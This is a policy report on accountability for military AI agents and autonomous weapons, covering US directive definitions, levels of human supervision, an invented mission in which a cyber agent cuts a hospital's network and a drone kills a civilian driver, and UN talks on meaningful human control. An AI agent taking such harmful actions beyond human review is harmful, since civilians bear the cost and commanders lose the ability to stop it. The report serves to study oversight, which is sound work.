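# Accountability for AI agents that carry out military missions with little human supervision

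## What military AI agents are and what missions they run

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, plan operations, break into computer networks and guide weapons. For years, most of this software did one job at a time, such as labelling the vehicles in a photograph, and a person decided what to do about them. Developers now build systems that work towards a goal through many steps, few of which people check, and militaries have begun to buy them. When a mission run by such a system kills a civilian or cuts off a hospital's computers, it can be hard to say who is accountable, because the harmful act may be one that no person chose, saw or could have stopped at the time.

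### Agents, automation, chatbots and weapons

An agentic AI system, or AI agent, is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, breaks it into steps and carries them out with tools or machines, changing its plan as it goes. The tools may be a search engine, code that exploits a security flaw, or a drone's motors. In most current agents, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, does the planning, though rule-based agents existed for decades before these. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree. It grows with the complexity of the system's surroundings and goal, how much of the work it does alone, and its ability to adapt. In their view, a system can be autonomous without being agentic, but an agent needs some autonomy.

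AI agents differ from plain automation, in which people make the main decisions beforehand. In the 1980s, Tomahawk cruise missiles already steered by matching camera images of the ground against stored ones. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, describes this technique as the forerunner of today's visual navigation. The missile corrected its course, but people had already set the target and route. Agents also differ from chatbots, which answer and then wait. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, gives the example of a holiday in Italy. A generative tool suggests when to go, while an agent books the flights, reserves the hotel and adjusts the itinerary.

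An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 uses essentially this definition, which depends on what a person still has to do, not on whether the system plans. A warship's Phalanx gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon but hardly an agent, because it detects an incoming missile and fires at it with little or no planning. A program that drafts supply orders for a division is an agent but not a weapon. A drone that searches a valley for an hour and attacks what it finds is both an agent and an autonomous weapon.

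*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, argues that software directing many drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can pick targets and send munitions against them without an operator. The software would then be deciding whether to strike, and a rule written for munitions would not cover it. This seems right, but the paper would also include any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Under that wording, a program that reroutes ammunition lorries might need the same approval as a missile.

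Companies do not agree on what an agent is either. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* compares the definitions published by leading technology and consulting firms across seven features: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning from feedback, memory, planning, collaboration with people or other programs, and perception of the surroundings. Autonomy was the only feature that all the firms required, and they meant different things by it. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey describes a customer-service chatbot as a rudimentary agent. A defence ministry that orders "agentic capabilities" can therefore receive little more than a chatbot, or a system with more freedom than it knew it was buying, and its testers will not know which tests to run.

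CSIS's remedy is to judge a system's agency by where it sits in an organisation rather than by its features alone. CSIS keeps benchmark tests of the model and field trials of how a machine copes with its environment, but holds that neither would reveal, for instance, that a planning tool has ended debate among a commander's staff. The drawback is that each classification applies only to a particular use of a product, so the same software must be classified again whenever a headquarters gives it a new power.

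### Drones, cyber agents and decision-support tools

Drones are the most visible of the systems this report covers. In Ukraine, a strike with one first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using a live camera feed, takes three to six people, according to CSIS. They include the pilot, an operator who watches for jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software could take over each of these jobs.

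Cyber agents look for a way into a computer network, choose or write the code to exploit it, and then act inside the network, adjusting as its defences respond. Rickli and Knappe describe designs in which one agent gathers intelligence, another writes the attack code and a third composes messages to deceive the victim's staff.

Decision-support tools rank, recommend or plan, but leave the formal decision to a person. They can still be agentic. *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2024, urged the Pentagon to try agents for prioritizing targets, forecasting fuel and munitions shortages, and writing orders once a commander has picked a plan. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project, for which Scale AI won a contract in March 2025, has since pursued much of this. Its agents are meant to simulate war games and refine the resulting plans.

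When an agent chains steps together, the person who approves the result normally sees none of the smaller choices behind it. An agent that proposes one search area has already made dozens of these choices, such as which sensor reports to trust, how old a report may be and which roads to leave out. If, for illustration, each step is right 98 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and never caught, a chain of thirty steps has about a 55 per cent chance (0.98^30) of being free of error. Real agents do better when they check and repair their own work, and worse when an opponent feeds them false data.

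Agents also change their plans during a mission. If a bridge is down or a radar switches on, the agent looks for another way to reach its goal, and within an hour it may no longer be following the plan a commander approved. Unless the agent must ask for approval of the new plan, the commander's approval covers only the goal and some limits, and the agent chooses the means.

When jamming, hills or distance cut the radio link, a drone that depends on its pilot crashes or drifts off, but one that doesn't need a pilot can carry on. Nobody can then veto its choices or tell it that the situation on the ground has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that operator logs and video may not exist either, which may leave investigators with little evidence.

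The last complication is that uncertainty can be lost when agents work on one another's outputs. In the workflows that Rickli and Knappe describe, one agent starts from another's result and passes its own to the next. The first agent may rate a location as a possible launch site, but the third may receive only the coordinates.

### An invented mission

The following mission is invented, and no real operation lies behind it.

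A brigade wants to destroy mobile rocket launchers hidden behind the enemy's front. A decision-support tool combines satellite pictures, intercepted radio traffic and road maps to propose a search area, which the commander approves. An air-defence radar covers the approach, so the brigade orders a cyber agent to blind it. The agent finds that the radar sends its data through a regional network, so it disables that network, which also serves a hospital.

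Twelve drones take off with orders to find and attack launchers inside the search area. At minute 40 jamming cuts the link to all of them, and they continue. At minute 95 one of them strikes a lorry carrying pipes and kills its driver. The drone's recognition software had classed the pipes as launch tubes, and nobody in the brigade saw the image before the strike.

In place of a checklist of features, CSIS proposes six questions to ask of any agentic system. The table puts them to this mission.

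| Subject | What CSIS asks | In the invented mission |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the workflow | Does the system generate options, route information or execute decisions? | The planning assistant generates an option. The cyber agent and the drones execute. |
| Delegated authority | What can it start alone, and what needs human approval? | The search area needed approval. Disabling the network and striking the lorry did not. |
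| Teaming | Does it work with people or with other agents? | The drones search an area that one program proposed, under cover that another provided. |
| Accountability | Who is responsible when it acts: developers, operators, commanders or institutions? | The commander approved the area. No order names anyone for the network or the lorry. |
| Time | How do earlier design and workflow choices shape its output? | Engineers chose the training images of launchers long before take-off. |
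| Human practice | Which routines does it disrupt, and how? | Staff officers who once compared several areas now check one. |

The entries on authority and accountability do not match because the brigade delegated two decisions that could kill people without recording who would answer for them. If someone had to fill in the table before the mission, CSIS's questions would expose that omission, but they cannot be used to determine who is at fault afterwards.

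### Targeting, the rules on attack, and what it means to answer for one

Militaries choose targets through a repeating procedure called the targeting cycle. In American joint doctrine it has six phases: (1) the commander sets objectives; (2) staff officers identify and rank targets; (3) they match weapons to the targets; (4) the commander decides and assigns forces; (5) units plan and carry out the mission; and (6) analysts assess the result to inform the next round. For targets that turn up during an operation, units run a faster loop inside the fifth phase: find, fix (establish the exact position), track, target, engage, assess. Militaries use planning assistants mostly in the early phases and drones mostly in the fifth. The commander of the invented mission gave approval in the fourth phase, when nobody knew the lorry existed.

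International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including the protection of civilians. Its main rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States never ratified, though it accepts the core of these rules as customary law. Distinction requires the parties to attack only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that are excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm excessive. A lorry full of pipes for civilian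 use is not a lawful target, so an inquiry into the driver's death would focus largely on what anyone did to verify it. The network is a harder case because the radar's use of it may make it a military objective, and the foreseeable harm to patients would then weigh against the attack.

Responsibility, accountability and liability are easily confused, but one can apply without another. Responsibility is the broadest. A person is responsible for tasks that are theirs to do and for outcomes that others can fairly attribute to them. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for conduct to a body that can impose consequences, such as a military inquiry or a parliament. Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or a claim for compensation. The brigade's commander is responsible for approving the search area, and is accountable if an inquiry can demand the reasons and end the commander's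 career because of them. Criminal liability would require more, including proof of what the commander knew or intended. A state may owe compensation for the driver's death even if no individual has committed a crime.

### What armed forces had fielded by late 2026

Guidance in the last stretch of flight is the clearest example of an autonomous function that has become routine. A Ukrainian pilot picks a target on the screen, the drone's software locks on, and the drone finishes the attack even if jamming cuts the link. According to Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, large-scale use began in 2025 for small quadcopters and in 2026 for medium-range fixed-wing drones. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that these larger drones hit Russian supply lines more than 100 kilometres away. Such drones are semi-autonomous because a person still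 chooses the target.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drone hit rates rose from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent, and that one or two drones often do what previously took eight or nine. It also rates the precision as modest. Ukrainian units expect a strike to land within a reasonable radius of the target, not on an exact point, so people nearby could be harmed.

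Armed forces also routinely use AI for target recognition and help with navigation, and software that proposes targets is becoming routine. Rickli and Knappe cite reports that the US military used Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that incorporates Anthropic's language model Claude, in the 2026 war against Iran. The system proposed hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked by importance, and American forces struck around a thousand targets in the first 24 hours. Armed forces publish little about their own cyber agents. The best-known case comes from Anthropic, a supplier, which reported in November 2025 that Chinese actors had used AI agents in an espionage campaign against 30 organisations.

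Whether anyone has fielded a drone that does everything from search to strike depends on the standard used. CSIS wrote in mid-2026 that no one had "fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that takes a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. But in the same paper, CSIS warned that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements are consistent only if the second uses the lower standard of Directive 3000.09, under which a weapon need only select and engage a target by itself to count as autonomous.

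A few poorly documented cases meet the lower bar. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage believe a Russian drone chose its own target before it killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Small Wars Journal discusses a drone developer's unconfirmed account of a Ukrainian test in 2024. In September 2026, *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) said that a battlefield dominated by such weapons had "not yet arrived", but that hundreds or thousands of them were plausible within a few years. The drones in the invented mission, which search without a link for 55 minutes, therefore go beyond routine practice in late 2026.

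The United States is reorganising to buy and use such systems in quantity. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services. The new command is to have "service-like authorities", powers like those of the Army or Navy, to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the whole force. An interim team, Project Agincourt, is preparing for the command by linking front-line operators directly with manufacturers (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

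The command does not yet exist. A memorandum of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memorandum, the defense secretary can delegate available authorities if Congress passes none. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the approved mission, which is to work with industry to build and sustain unmanned systems cheaply and at scale, and to deliver "persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". The quoted mission does not mention supervising these systems or investigating the harm they do.

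## Levels of human supervision

American policy classifies weapons by who selects the target, while reporters, academics and many officials describe supervision by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. The two sets of terms overlap enough that people use them interchangeably, but they differ on some of the cases in which investigators would most want to know who could have stopped a strike.

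### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. An operator is a person, so a program that picks a target is not an operator.

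A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. The system may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, as long as a person keeps control of the selection. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch. Crews using these missiles rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the target they selected.

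The directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system as a kind of autonomous weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. The weapon picks and attacks its own targets, and the operator can only stop it.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends largely on the meaning of "specific target group". The directive requires a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. An attack can be semi-autonomous if the order is to destroy the six tanks that a scout has just seen by the river, but not if the order is to destroy any tank in the valley. The drones in the invented mission had orders to attack launchers inside a search area. Those orders specify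 a type of target and a place, so the drones are autonomous weapons even though a commander approved the area.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of tanks and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it 20 minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. According to the article, letting the swarm hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the target would be held accountable for an unlawful strike. The Department of Defense's directive sets no fixed period after which a target selection expires. It requires only that a weapon finish its attack within a time and area consistent with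 what the commander and operator intended or, if it cannot, stop or ask for further input.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop if a person must approve an action, on the loop if a person can veto it, and out of the loop if a person can do neither while it happens. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these phrases to the directive's categories of weapons. The human is in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for operator-supervised weapons, and out of the loop for other autonomous weapons.

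The directive never uses the word "loop", but a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This is wrong about the text, which defines weapons that need no operator after activation and provides a route for approving them. The Congressional Research Service also notes that American policy does not prohibit such weapons. The official may still have been right about practice. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying one.

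The two sets of terms correspond least closely for semi-autonomous weapons. The directive classifies these weapons by whether a person selected the target, which may happen well before impact, and not by whether anyone can still call the weapon back. A Ukrainian pilot who locks a drone on to a truck is in the loop at that moment. If jamming then cuts the link, the pilot is out of the loop for the rest of the flight, but the drone is semi-autonomous throughout. This makes little difference if only a few seconds remain, but over several minutes a bus could pull up beside the truck, and the pilot would be unable to call off the strike.

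The directive classifies a weapon as operator-supervised based on its design, while "on the loop" describes whether a person can veto an attack at the time. A drone built with an abort button therefore still counts as operator-supervised when the radio link fails or the operator is looking at another screen, even though nobody can veto its attack in either case.

"Out of the loop" can also understate human involvement, because a person still decides to launch the weapon and chooses where, when and why to use it. The Congressional Research Service explains that the "human judgment" required by American policy includes these wider decisions and does not have to mean manual control. How much judgment the rules require is a separate question from whether a person picks the target.

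The two vocabularies also cover different things. The Department of Defense directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, but people can also talk about a human being in the loop of a cyberattack or a supply plan. "The loop" can also cover different steps. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a White House rule against using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. That loop includes the staff work that informs the decision, while in talk about drones the loop often means only the last decision to attack. DiNapoli also cites the legal scholar Brian Cox's description of a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as the operator prefers. For such a system, the phrase describes the current setting rather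 than a permanent feature of the machine.

### A five-level scale

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) offers a finer scale. For each level, it describes what the machine does, what role remains for the person, the main risk, and the kind of human engagement needed to contain that risk. The Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), part of the US National Defense University, published the paper in April 2026, but the views are Annett and Giordano's own and not official policy.

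| Level | What the machine does | What the person does | Risk named | Engagement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decides directly | Overconfidence in data-driven results | Interpret and validate the outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts outcomes, shapes courses of action | Keeps primary authority, with structured reliance on AI | Narrower choices and early bias | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
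| 3. Supervisory autonomy | Carries out constrained tasks and adjusts within set parameters | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring; machine-driven action becomes normal | Fixed points for intervention and enforced reviews |
| 4. Conditional autonomy | Selects and executes independently within defined mission sets | Exercises authority beforehand, in design and authorization | Responsibility spreads across the system's life cycle | Built-in ethical constraints and a structure for accountability |
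| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs its own actions across complex environments | Keeps strategic oversight, away from the moment of execution | Harm that is hard to attribute, escalation, unclear command | Institutional control, validation before deployment, limits in doctrine |

The scale is most useful at its lowest levels, which cover software that the directive leaves out. A Level 1 tool might flag a vehicle as a possible rocket launcher. A Level 2 tool might present three plans for destroying it, and the officer who chooses among them may never consider others. Annett and Giordano write that early use of such tools in intelligence and surveillance has already narrowed the options people see before they start their review. They give no example or measurement, so their claim is better read as a plausible warning than as a finding.

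They also hold that risk grows when human engagement weakens, not simply when autonomy increases. If so, a Level 2 planning tool whose users have stopped questioning it could do more harm than a Level 4 weapon that guards a ship in empty waters.

Another difficulty is that each row pairs a machine's function with a person's role, and the two can vary separately. In the invented mission, the drones select their own targets while their link works, as at Level 4. If an operator is watching and can call off an attack, however, the human role is that of Level 3. Commanders may adjust the level according to mission and risk, with mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates. But a commander who can change the level during a mission needs to know whether the machine's function or the person's role has changed.

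### Classifying a mission step by step

The brigade could truthfully say that its mission had a human in the loop, because the commander approved the search area. The table classifies each step separately.

| Step in the invented mission | Human in, on or out of the loop | Category in the directive | INSS level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planning tool weighs reports and proposes a search area | Out, for the smaller choices behind the proposal | Not covered, if the tool is not part of a weapon system | 2 |
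| The commander approves the area | In | Not covered, for the same reason | 2 |
| The cyber agent disables the regional network | Out, unless an operator was watching and could stop it | Excluded as a cyber capability | 4 |
| The drones search with a working link, up to minute 40 | On, if an operator is watching and can stop an attack | Autonomous; also operator-supervised if designed for intervention | 3 or 4 |
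| The drones search without a link, minutes 40 to 95 | Out | Unchanged | 4 |
| A drone strikes the lorry | Out | Unchanged | 4 |

A single label for the whole mission hides most of the differences in supervision between its steps. If the brigade labels the mission by its best-supervised step, it implies that somebody approved the strike, when the commander approved only the area to search. Labelling it by its least-supervised step is safer as a warning, but "human out of the loop" would wrongly suggest that the commander had no part in what followed, even though the commander's choice of area exposed everyone driving through it to the drones.

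Chaining steps together also weakens the one approval that was given, because that approval does not cover earlier choices the approver never saw or later choices a machine had yet to make.

The drones' position in the loop changes at minute 40, although no one has changed their software or orders. Their category in the directive stays the same because it depends on what they were built to do. A classification of their position in the loop written before take-off would therefore have to list the conditions it depends on, such as a working link and an operator at the controls.

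### How many people review takes

Suppose the brigade had wanted a person to approve every decision while the link lasted. Assume that each drone raises one decision a minute, such as whether to attack a vehicle it has found, and that a reviewer needs 15 seconds for each. Twelve drones then create 12 × 15 = 180 seconds of review every minute. One operator has only 60 seconds in a minute, so the brigade needs at least 180 ÷ 60 = 3 operators who do nothing else. More generally:

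operators needed = drones × decisions per drone per minute × seconds per review ÷ 60

Over the first 40 minutes, the drones would send 480 requests for a decision, which would take two hours in total to review. Three operators could keep up only if the requests came at even intervals and no operator ever paused, asked a colleague or looked at an image twice. If all twelve drones sent a request at once, each operator would have four to review, and the last would wait 45 seconds. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 750 metres in that time. To keep its operators busy for no more than 70 per cent of the time, the brigade would need five of them (3 ÷ 0.7 is about 4.3).

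A lone operator with too many decisions to review properly could spend five seconds on each, or review a third of them properly and leave the rest. With a human in the loop, a drone that gets no answer holds its fire and may lose the target. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks anyway, so an understaffed brigade strikes things that nobody has checked. A busy headquarters therefore has a reason to move its operators from in the loop to on the loop, because the backlog would no longer hold up attacks.

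The same arithmetic helps check manufacturers' promises. Just Security quotes Anduril, an American arms company, describing teams of autonomous systems "under the command of a single human operator". If each decision takes 15 seconds to review and each drone produces one a minute, a single operator can supervise four drones. With twelve drones, the operator could review only one decision from each every three minutes, so the drones would have to make two thirds of their decisions without review or have fewer to make.

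Even so, reviewing strikes takes fewer people than piloting the drones. CSIS counts three to six people for one strike with a first-person-view drone, so twelve simultaneous strikes with separate crews would occupy 36 to 72 people. Armies short of soldiers will want to use fewer. The calculation of review time shows only how long a reviewer has, and a person can spend 15 seconds on an image and still approve it without really checking it.

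### Weapons that doctrine keeps semi-autonomous

Some weapons can operate with full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security. Its main example is Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones, which are reportedly used as semi-autonomous weapons. When connected to the company's Lattice software, they can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said the operator must decide whether to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop.

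The directive's wording permits this because it defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended" to do. A unit that keeps losing drones to jamming might drop the approval step, which would immediately turn the same aircraft into an autonomous weapon without any redesign. Manufacturers and military services also have a reason to prefer the semi-autonomous label, since it exempts a weapon from the senior review that most autonomous ones need.

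The Department of Defense directive exempts a weapon from review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to function autonomously, so having a less autonomous mode as well does not exempt it. Combatant commanders must also make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. These rules cover declared autonomous modes and unauthorised changes in the field, but they do less about a capability that is present in the software when the developer maintains that no one intends to use it.

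It also makes more sense to classify weapons by the tasks people leave to them than by how advanced they are. The Israeli Harpy could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, without anything like today's AI, and according to Just Security it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Altius is far more sophisticated, but its operator reportedly makes the final decision. Ranking the two by sophistication would put the Altius under closer scrutiny, even though the Harpy appears to act with less human supervision.

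Outsiders cannot apply a definition based on use by looking at the weapon. A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described how forces in Libya used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, to find and engage convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes in full. The drone's specifications cannot settle the dispute, because an investigator would have to establish what the crew selected before the connection ended, and the crew's own army may be the only body that knows.

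### Software that selects targets before a weapon is launched

CSIS wants targeting software to count as an autonomous weapon because the choice of target is moving from the drone or missile to the software that directs it. Such software can combine sensor feeds, assign targets to weapons and determine when and what to strike. Ukraine's battlefield-management program, Delta, began in 2016 as a volunteers' digital map and now combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' reports. CSIS expects such software to select and attack targets without people soon, but does not claim that Delta already does.

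The proposed definition would cover any agent that can do this, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". CSIS argues that this follows from the directive's existing test, which depends on what a person still has to do, not on what the system is made of. It also points to NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered the directive's revision. The memorandum treats AI as a stack of technologies and requires that people be able to monitor and correct the AI systems themselves, not just the munitions they direct.

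If a program sends a drone against a target and no person intervenes, the existing definition arguably covers the case already, because the program and the drone together form a weapon system that selects and engages targets. CSIS's wording would remove the doubt. The proposed definition does not cover a program that proposes a target for an officer to approve before a missile is fired, because a human has intervened. Only CSIS's broader clause about actions that can lead to a kill covers such a program, and that clause would also cover supply software.

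Much current use belongs to the second situation. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, describes how American planners used AI in the war against Iran. Clark says planners once asked AI only for a way to destroy a given target, but now also ask it to decide what to attack and with what, and to build the "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. On a conventional planning staff, many specialists check one another's work. Clark doubts that anyone can follow an AI system's reasoning in the same way.

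The House Armed Services Committee took a different approach from CSIS in its June 2026 defence bill. Section 1513 would require the Pentagon to update its policies for AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine lists planning, target development, matching weapons to targets and recommendations to engage among the uses covered. The section would therefore cover the brigade's planning tool without classing it as a weapon. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, likewise grouped targeting recommendations with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in a letter asking how the revised directive would prevent mistaken attacks on American troops.

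According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate committee's bill would require systems to allow supervision, intervention and termination by an operator, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. An inquiry could use those records to trace how a target reached an officer's screen, whatever category the software belonged to. Liang describes the House version as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon.

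Some experts do not think the current directive needs much revision. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating it as a Pentagon official in 2022, told NOTUS that its drafters had made it adaptable to new technology. Just Security accepts the basic categories but wants the Pentagon to explain how they apply to existing weapons, how narrowly a target group must be defined, and which category covers agents that plan and execute several steps. It favors keeping the definitions partly because governments have argued over the meaning of "lethal autonomous weapon" for more than a decade, and the armed forces, companies and Congress need a shared vocabulary.

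That case is persuasive for weapons. The scattered tanks and the Altius show the need for sharper boundaries, and a new set of categories would need the same ones. But no clarification of "select and engage" would cover planning software that leaves the formal selection to a person. Separate rules for such software, along the House committee's lines, would cover it without changing the weapon definitions. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who favours oversight by Congress, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part will be loosening restrictions in time as the software improves.

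## How much human control the rules require

An inquiry can use a label such as "on the loop" to describe a person's role in an attack, but not to judge whether that role was large enough. Governments have argued at the United Nations since 2014 about how large it must be. Much of the argument has been about "meaningful human control", the standard that people must have enough influence over the use of force, and enough understanding of it, to answer for it.

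### How the phrase entered the UN talks

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. It asked for such control over individual attacks, and wanted states to accept that principle first and settle the details later.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts or bans particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. Many governments adopted the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", but the members never agreed on it. American officials preferred the word "judgment", which a person can exercise over a weapon without steering it. Other critics found "meaningful"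 too subjective to apply.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, eventually worked with a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Successive drafts weakened this requirement from a ban to a recommendation. In November 2024, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the draft prohibited the use of weapons that operate without such control. By December 2025, the corresponding passage in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) said only that control "is needed" and that states "should" ensure it. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack meaningful control, and cared less about which term the text used for it.

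### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, is the best-known attempt to explain what makes control meaningful. They begin with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people control an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and that would respond to good reasons for acting otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this theory to a whole system of people, machines and procedures, and arrive at two conditions for meaningful control.

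The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that bear on the situation, and to the facts that make those reasons apply. One way to test this is to change the facts and see whether the behaviour changes. In the invented mission, the drone should have responded in opposite ways to a lorry full of pipes and a rocket launcher, but it treated them alike because it responded to the shape of the load, which is only a rough sign of what mattered. The cyber agent also failed the condition if nothing in its instructions or data made a hospital's dependence on the network count against disabling it.

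Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others can justifiably hold them answerable for those effects. Suppose the software mistakes pipes on a lorry for launch tubes. The engineer who chose the training images might have known that the software confused the two, while only the commander knew that lorries carried pipes through the valley. This would not meet the condition, because neither person had all the necessary understanding.

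Neither condition requires anyone to watch the drones. A weapon that reliably held its fire near civilians could meet the tracking condition without a radio link, while an officer who approves coordinates without knowing how the software produced them may fail the tracing condition. In this respect, the conditions test control better than counting button presses does. They give an inquiry two good things to look for, but the account does not specify how reliably a system must respond, and soldiers also mistake lorries for launchers. Nor does it rank the reasons when they conflict, as when the commander wants the launchers destroyed before they fire and the law requires more checking.

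### What the official standards ask for

The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2024), calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with context and can differ even between functions of the same weapon. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, due within 90 days, but the government had not published it by late September, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese news report.

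Britain's Ministry of Defence, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the system in real time or by setting limits on it beforehand. The policy is therefore more explicit than the American wording about control before launch, but it leaves the ministry to judge which contexts allow this kind of control.

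The principles of responsible use in NATO's 2021 AI strategy cover all military AI, not only weapons. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They are political commitments that no treaty enforces.

In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 42 states that called the expert group's May 2025 draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The statement endorsed the draft's approach, which ties compliance with the law to human judgement and control, rather than setting a standard of its own. A year later, more than 70 states had taken this position.

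Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present and a person supervises them and can intervene in time. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes.

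China supports a ban in principle but defines the banned weapons narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Acceptable weapons remain under human control, and a person can suspend them at any time. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would cover very few weapons.

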